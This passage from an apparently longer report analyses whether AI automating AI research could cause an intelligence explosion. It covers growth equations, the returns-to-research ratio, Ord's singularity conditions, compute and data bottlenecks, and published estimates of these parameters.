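Broadly read, recursive self-improvement includes any help that AI gives in building better AI, so both chip loops and the loop through company revenue meet the condition. Kremer's loop, which depended on human births, is the one clear exception. On this reading, the claim that an intelligence explosion requires AI that improves AI is true almost by definition.

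The chip loops are another reason the claim fails on the narrow reading, in which a system has to redesign itself. AI capability could accelerate even if AI worked only on circuit layouts or factory schedules and people wrote all the training code.

This matters for withholding research capabilities because a model that knew nothing about machine-learning methods could still be an excellent chip designer. It could also do office work, and its earnings would pay for more chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute used in AI development has recently grown 4.2 times a year, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times a year. On those figures, more than half of the doublings in effective compute came from chips. Human researchers would also keep improving the algorithms, with more chips for their experiments. If the restriction later ended, AI systems doing research would start with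 all the hardware built up in the meantime.

But the routes that remained open would be slower. Training a new model takes about three months, while replacing the stock of chips takes around a year and building a factory takes several. Chip-making also depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, so governments would have more time to respond and more places to intervene than if the whole feedback loop ran inside one company's data centres. A policy meant to prevent an intelligence explosion would have to cover chip design, chip production and perhaps general automation too. One meant only to delay it could concentrate on software, but the length of the delay would depend on how slow chip design and production remained. Davidson and colleagues expect those lags to shrink as AI improves, and see no physical reason why the number of chips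 could not eventually double in days, as fruit fly populations can.

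## The mathematical conditions for accelerating returns

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement uses up some of the easier discoveries, so the next one takes more work. Whether the software loop speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a deliberately simple model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In it, AI does all AI research, the number of chips is fixed, and progress consists of writing papers. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

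Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write 6 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, so progress slows. Now suppose successive doublings take only 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. Two researchers write 3 papers in a month and a half, and four write 4.5 in just over a month, so each doubling is faster than the last. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases. Progress slows if the work needed for a doubling more than doubles each time, because the number of researchers only doubles.

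### The growth equation

Charles Jones's equation, which showed earlier why a fixed human workforce makes slower and slower progress, also covers the software loop:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour. As before, δ is a constant, λ reflects duplicated effort and β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of A falls by about 30% each time A doubles.

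Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel get in one another's way. In a postscript to *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) suggested that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would do much more than *n* times as much science, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than two people talking can. That would put λ above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use λ = 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence on the question.

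When people do the research, L does not depend on A. When AI does all of it, the amount of labour is the stock of compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, everything depends on the last exponent. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if the two are equal, growth is exponential. The condition for acceleration is therefore

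r = λ/β > 1

This ratio is the returns to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. For the growth rate to stay constant while A doubles, the labour term L^λ must rise by a factor of 2^β, so effort must double β/λ times. Eth and Davidson count effort cumulatively, so two hundred people working for a year contribute twice as much as a hundred. In their papers example, where nobody duplicates anyone else's work, *r* is about 0.6 in the case that slows and 1.7 in the case that accelerates.

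In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. In this report, *r* always means the ratio λ/β. The ratio and the exponent both equal 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they usually differ. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.25. Cunningham and colleagues call the exponent a total elasticity. If it is above 1, software that is 1% better improves more than 1% faster in absolute terms.

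The equation is an assumption borrowed from economics, and the evidence that it fits AI research is mostly indirect. Eth and Davidson point to solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell for decades by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. This evidence mainly concerns manufacturing, and software research might behave differently.

### Ten doublings at three rates of return

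In this model each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

| Time in months | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 (r = 1.5) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fifth doubling | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.3 | 6 | 28.5 |
| First ten doublings together | 31 | 60 | 148 |
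| First twenty doublings together | 36.5 | 120 | 983 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take just over two and a half years in the accelerating case and more than twelve years in the slowing case. The next ten take less than six months in the accelerating case and about seventy years in the slowing one. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take less than 38 months in total, so the equation has a singularity within that time.

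The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, *r* is still 1.5, but each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last instead of 16%. Ten doublings then take 45 months instead of 31. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a second parameter, *p*, for how much the pace of progress responds to an immediate doubling of labour. In the basic model *p* equals λ, but it is lower if experiments also need scarce compute, which makes acceleration harder to achieve.

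Progress can also be fast when *r* is below 1, because handing research over to AI may speed it up greatly at the start. Eth and Davidson imagine that software efficiency is already doubling every month when AI takes over research. With *r* at 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still become about 30 times as efficient in less than a year, which they consider roughly comparable to the recent combined gains from software, chips and spending. With *r* at 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

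### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Whenever *r* is above 1, the standard equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord showed in August 2026 that this result depends on the form of the equation and is not true of accelerating growth in general. Consider a different equation:

dA/dt = k × A × log A

The growth rate is now proportional to log A, so it keeps rising and A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. If A starts at 2 and reaches 4 after six months, it will be 16 after a year, 256 after eighteen months and 65,536 after two years. But A is finite at every date, because infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but in the long run the doubling times shrink only about as fast as the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of those fractions grows without limit.

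This equation could apply if each AI researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of its colleagues, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. But a little duplicated effort or a slight rise in difficulty would change the outcome. Ord says this case would hardly matter if improvement were continuous.

The standard equation assumes that improvement is continuous, with better software immediately supplying more research labour, which immediately improves the software again. In practice, a company has to train a model before using it to develop the next one. If every round takes the same time, A can never become infinite, however large the gains.

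Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current value. A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It grows much faster than exponentially, but it is still finite after any number of rounds. If A grew continuously under the same rule, it would become infinite in the time that a single round takes.

### Ord's theorem

For a loop that moves in rounds, let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the successive generation times, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the amounts that the rounds add to A. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if

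- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and
- G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows without limit.

If the times do not have a finite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A can never exceed its starting value plus that sum. If the times have a finite sum but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and their gains raise A past any given finite level before that date.

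The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total time to be finite. If generations take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on, the generation time approaches zero but the total is infinite. If they take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a month and so on, the total is two months.

A loop has no singularity if its generation times shrink too slowly, however large the gain per round. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 months and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A would exceed 2,000 in less than two months, and the next round would give it more than 600 digits, yet this loop has no singularity. In the second, the *n*th round lasts 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity after about 101 months, but a month before then A would have risen by only about 460. The first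 loop would plainly be more dangerous, so the absence of a singularity is not much reassurance.

Doubling time depends on both the generation time, which is how long each round takes, and how much each round achieves. If every round takes six months but the gains keep growing, the doubling time can fall towards zero. The shrinking doubling times in the accelerating column of the table therefore show that growth is faster than exponential, but this growth leads to a singularity only if the rounds also become short enough.

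### Solomonoff's model with a minimum generation time

In the familiar version of Solomonoff's argument, which is Ord's simplification, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another six months, and so on. This version meets both conditions of the theorem because the rounds add up to four years and the speed doubles in each one.

In his own, more detailed model, Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years while only people worked on it, and that this rate would rise in proportion to the size of the computer science community, including machines. He calculated that the infinity would arrive after 4.6 years if a year's spending at the starting prices could buy machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth it would take 21.5, about 17 years longer than with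 the full amount.

Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid, and he concluded only that a hundredfold expansion within 11 years was very likely. His model left out the growing difficulty of research, which amounts to setting β to zero, although chip companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the historical pace of improvement.

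A minimum generation time greatly changes the simplified example. In the table below, computing speed starts at 1 and doubles at the end of each round. Each round is half as long as the previous one until the rounds reach the minimum length.

| Time elapsed | No minimum | Minimum of 3 months | Minimum of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 | 8 | 4 |
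| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 years | no value | 512 | 16 |
| 6 years | no value | 8,192 | 32 |

If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings still happen on the original schedule. Growth is then exponential, with speed rising sixteenfold every year. The growth rate no longer increases, but after six years speed reaches 8,192 times its starting value, compared with 8 times if every doubling had taken two years.

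The twelve-month column suggests that requiring a minimum interval between generations of AI could be one way to pace the loop. But the example assumes that every round doubles the speed, no matter how long it lasts. A developer that had to wait a year might put more improvements into each generation, and a rule about timing alone would then achieve less than the table implies.

How short the rounds could become is uncertain. Davidson and Houlden suggest that developers could use some of their software gains to shorten training instead of making models more capable. In the accelerating example with *r* at 1.5, the doubling time halves after every four doublings of software. If one extra doubling goes into halving the length of training, the doubling time halves after every five doublings instead. The first ten doublings then take about 35 months rather than 31, so retraining delays progress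 only slightly.

That calculation assumes that training can keep getting shorter. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time. Developers can change the software around a model very quickly, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out unless the model itself improves. If each generation continued to bring the same percentage gain, progress would start out exponential at a human pace, accelerate as generations became shorter, and then become exponential again at a much faster pace. It would level off if AI approached some limit to its capabilities.

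### What early measurements can show

The calculations so far assume that λ and β are constant. Cunningham and colleagues describe how these values could change and produce only a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that process to zero, the total would only halve. Progress might accelerate at first, but it would stall unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Some parts of the software may also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

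Ord argues that this uncertainty limits what early data can show. A singularity depends on the whole future course of the loop, and faster progress later can offset slow progress in one period. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many economic models would imply a singularity. But if the growth rate just kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite. Ord still counts a measured *r* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might also require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

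### Efficiency and capability

The basic model measures AI software by how much labour it supplies, partly because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. The choice of unit can change the apparent shape of progress. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which rates chess players. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord points out that a model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but not any rise in intelligence. He thinks it may understate the explosion, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

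Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects instead that the basic model treats labour as just a quantity, so a large enough group of weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The basic model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

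Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute produces on them. People do the remaining tasks. The number of people and the stock of chips are fixed. A is now the general level of AI technology, and raising it improves both capability and efficiency.

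The model has three new parameters:

- η is the percentage rise in efficiency when A rises by 1%.
- μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do when A rises by 1%.
- σ measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. It lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 extra work on other tasks does not help at all.

Efficiency and capability each have their own return:

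r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

When η is 1, the efficiency return equals the *r* of the basic model. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the smaller of the two returns is above 1.

Rapid gains in efficiency are not enough if AI never learns to do some research tasks. Suppose it can do only nine-tenths of them. Even if AI labour becomes almost free, people still have to do the last tenth. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0, total research can never exceed 10 times what people could do alone, which is the limit from Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times, because extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human work. In either case, research effort eventually stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

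Gains in capability are not enough alone either. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to supply the labour of another 1,000. Teaching the AI to do more tasks spreads its labour over more of the research but does not increase the amount of labour, so the company can never have more than the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. Efficiency gains increase the supply of AI labour, as population growth does for human labour. Without them, a fixed number of AI researchers faces ever harder problems.

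In the earlier example, λ is 0.75, β is 0.5 and η is 1, so the efficiency return is 1.5 and the basic model predicts acceleration. But if σ is 0.5 and μ is 0.2, so that each doubling of A removes about 13% of the tasks that still need people, the capability return is 0.6 and progress eventually slows. To sustain the acceleration, each doubling would have to remove more than about 21% of those remaining tasks. AI would not have to take over every task by any particular date, as long as the share of tasks that need people kept shrinking fast enough.

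Tadepalli's distinction differs from the everyday one. In the model, any improvement at a task AI can already do is a gain in efficiency, even if the AI becomes better than any human at choosing what to research. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and cannot describe fully automated research.

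Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broader abilities useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ability has to improve for the software loop to accelerate. AI could become much better at optimising its own training while progressing more slowly at work where good data is scarce or results are hard to check. General measures of AI's usefulness could therefore be a poor guide to whether a restriction on the loop was working.

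In Tadepalli's model, lowering the larger of the two returns doesn't affect long-run acceleration until it falls below the smaller one. He estimates that the return to efficiency is more likely to be the smaller one. If so, a policy that only slowed AI's spread to new research tasks might leave long-run acceleration unchanged. Permanently reserving some essential tasks for people would have a larger effect, because the human share of tasks could then never fall below that level. In the model, this rules out a self-sustaining acceleration but could still allow a very large speed-up. If people kept a tenth of the tasks, research effort could reach at most 10 times the human level with σ at 0 and 100 times with σ at 0.5. If they kept a hundredth, the limits would be 100 and 10,000 times.

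## Whether diminishing returns or scarce computing power would stop the acceleration

The software loop accelerates if *r* is above 1, but the equations don't determine *r*. Sceptics think the history of research suggests that *r* is low, or that chips or data would run short before progress got very far.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the fullest case against such acceleration. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude beyond the human level. He considers this an extraordinary claim, so he thinks its defenders need strong evidence that such growth will happen, not just that it could.

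### Harder ideas and rising effort

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, drug companies won American approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they won less than one. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put far more money and people into the work. By the end, a given amount of research effort achieved one-eighteenth as much as at the start.

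Thorstad allows that AI systems doing research would find it easier than people do to master a large body of existing knowledge. But the easy discoveries would be gone for them too, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. He concedes that this may not matter much for progress that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", but his argument is about growth that continues through many rounds of improvement.

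Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a small difference in design ability separated someone who could invent a computer from someone who would invent nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and is no evidence about later rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

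The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more explicit model, in which the speed of improvement equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed per unit of improvement. Bostrom supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant effort, which implies that recalcitrance falls as capacity rises. Once AI also supplies the effort in the model, the speed of improvement grows with the square of the AI's intelligence, which becomes infinite after 18 months. In an earlier version of his paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad points out that the research effort behind the gains Bostrom relied on actually rose about eighteenfold.

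Thorstad is right about the history, and it undermines Bostrom's model. But rising effort does not by itself show that a feedback loop would slow down. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of capacity, which puts *r* at about 5, as in the historical estimate for the chip technology loop. Eth and Davidson think such figures may be somewhat too high, because chip factories also gained from practice and larger scale. Even so, Thorstad's best example of diminishing returns comes from a field where returns were well above the threshold. The chip industry had to hire its extra researchers, but if each doubling of capacity had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated.

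Thorstad also objects that more computing power does not bring a proportional gain in intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This counts against a rapid rise in intelligence, but less so against a rapid rise in the amount of research labour, because twice the capacity can run twice as many copies of the same AI. If *r* is 5, each doubling of capacity would only have to add about 15% to research labour for progress to keep its pace. This reply depends on more copies being able to substitute for better ones, which Tadepalli disputes.

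The physical limits Thorstad lists mostly concern chips. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. The software loop avoids these limits because it uses existing chips, but software must have limits too. Thorstad suspects that some algorithms are already close to theirs, since people have worked on them for decades. Eth and Davidson use the human brain to argue that there is still room for improvement. By common estimates, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26, or about a hundred times as many. That leaves at least six or seven doublings of training efficiency before AI learns as efficiently as people do, and Eth and Davidson see no reason why the human level should be the limit.

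They accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches its ceiling. They infer that an explosion is more likely if AI takes over research soon, while many improvements remain. A restriction that left people to find the easier improvements first might therefore make an explosion less likely as well as delay it, although a larger stock of chips would make one more likely.

### Estimates of *r* for AI software

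To estimate *r*, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems has become about 28% more efficient each year. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States both grew by around 7% a year from 1970 to 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of 4. Eth and Davidson say to take this estimate "with an especially large grain of salt".

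They rely more on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition. From 2012 to 2022, the compute needed to train a system to a fixed level of accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on computer vision and deep learning. The table also includes later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Tadepalli lists with his own.

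| What improved | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Estimate given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Epoch AI |
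| Learning from less data in games | 1.6 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Epoch AI |

Only chess has a central estimate below 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Eth and Davidson think *r* might double if the estimates included techniques that developers apply after training, such as better prompts and tools, and double again if they included new abilities as well as lower costs. Adjusting for both gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. Both adjustments are judgements, and without them the case for passing the threshold would be much weaker.

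Another weakness is that most of these studies measure the computation needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can support depends on the computation needed to run the model. Eth and Davidson expect the two to fall at similar rates, as they did in image recognition. Tadepalli tries to measure the computation needed for running models directly. His main source tracks how much open models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combining this with three estimates based on training, he finds that efficiency has risen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at the leading companies grew almost as fast, by a factor of about 2.4 a year, which gives a return to efficiency of 1.07.

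In Tadepalli's model, AI must also keep taking over research tasks fast enough. To estimate how fast this happens, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling removes about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting return to capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. This assumes that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty, which may not hold for short decisions that need much judgement.

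When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. The result does show how little the historical figures can settle. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, in line with the more optimistic estimates, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

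### More researchers with the same chips

Almost all of these estimates come from periods when researchers' compute grew every year. If the extra compute produced some of the improvements, dividing the improvements by the growth in the number of researchers alone overstates how productive their labour was. An AI company with a fixed number of chips could add millions of AI researchers, but they would have to share those chips for their experiments.

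Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. In Tadepalli's model, σ described substitution between different research tasks. If σ is above 1, a team can make up for a shortage of compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If σ is 0, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, so extra researchers have nothing to do. If σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

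The table shows what happens when compute stays fixed, labour and compute have equal weight, and AI multiplies the amount of labour.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | about 320,000 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.8 | 8.3 times | 14 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

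If σ is below 1, research effort has a maximum, however much labour AI supplies. The maximum is 16 times the starting level if σ is 0.8 and twice that level if σ is 0.5. A value slightly below 1 therefore allows a large speed-up, but not one that keeps growing.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this to the software loop. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when *r* is above 1, as in the basic model. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by the weight on labour must be above 1, so with equal weights *r* would have to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, the loop accelerates only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

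They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, that suggests the two are good substitutes. If they barely changed the mix, it suggests that they need both. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the model:

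- **Compute as the input.** Here K is simply the amount of computing power available for research. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily.
- **Frontier experiments as the input.** Here K is replaced by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour can hardly replace experiments at all.

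The two versions disagree because calculations became cheaper while the largest models grew enormously. Companies bought far more calculations per employee as the price fell, which looks like substitution of computing power for labor. But nearly full-size experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do with something they cannot do without.

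Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The first version has better data, but accounting for the size of the largest models changed its result drastically, which should not have happened if that version were correct. For the second version, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in the same year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the estimate of σ would not be affected, but if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate could be badly wrong.

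The disagreement depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Eth and Davidson think better software can relieve the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that size. Experiments and AI labour would then both become more plentiful as software improved, so it would matter much less how well one could replace the other. But if researchers only learn something useful from experiments on models nearly as large as the largest, and those models grow as fast as software improves, better software won't let researchers run more useful experiments.

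Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed thousandfold reduction in the compute each experiment needs doesn't affect whether the loop accelerates, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. To prevent a bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers might also catch more bugs beforehand, stop unpromising experiments early, or turn to methods that need little compute, such as better tools for existing models.

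A fixed stock of chips could also make good ideas harder to find. In the past, each increase in compute let developers look for improvements at a scale nobody had tried before. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that training algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. They illustrate an extreme case in which the amount of training compute limits how much better algorithms can help, and developers who reach that limit gain nothing from further algorithms until they get more chips. The past record may overstate the problem, because developers who expected ever more compute had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without it.

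Eth and Davidson reduce their best guess for *r* from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to allow for fixed compute. They put the chance of a software-driven explosion at between 30% and 60%, assuming that AI has automated all AI research, the stock of chips is fixed and people do not intervene. The compute bottleneck is the most serious technical objection to the software loop, since a low σ would stop the acceleration even with a high *r*. If experiments are the bottleneck, keeping AI labour out of research would slow progress relatively little, and limiting the chips available for experiments would slow it more. If labour can replace compute, a restriction would need to control AI labour.

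### The threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid choosing between production functions. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their September 2026 version, the condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

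return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, which here include compute as well as people. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

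With a return of 1, research effort has to double for efficiency to double. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points makes AI useful enough to double research effort again, or about 15% more research effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

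Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over the same period. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff were judging their own work and human work is only part of what research needs.

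The comparison suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but the margin depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 times a year, for small-scale training, to 10 times a year, for the whole process of building a model. At 10 times a year, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

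### Whether data would run short

A company with enough chips and excellent algorithms could still lack suitable data for training its models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a forecast that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have partly avoided this problem by training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Much of AI research seems suitable for this method, since an agent can change code, run it and measure the result.

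Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the argument of Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, that the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion. AI research involves many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are worth pursuing, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge clusters of chips. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done, so an AI could not acquire it just by learning more efficiently from the data it has.

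Companies could create the data, but Reed expects this to take a long time. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, explaining their work aloud and helping the AI when it got stuck. He thinks it would take months to collect enough recordings to begin, and that the first attempt would fail. Developers would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Such delays could add several years to the process. Reed also thinks automated researchers would be especially weak at inventing new approaches to AI.

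Tom Davidson of Forethought, who helped estimate *r*, expects companies to overcome the data shortage. Their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and he told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". He also expects AI to find much more efficient ways to learn, since people manage with a tiny fraction of the data AI needs. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. If AI discovered a general way to learn that quickly, mostly by practising in simulated environments, it might need only a few real examples to master a new field.

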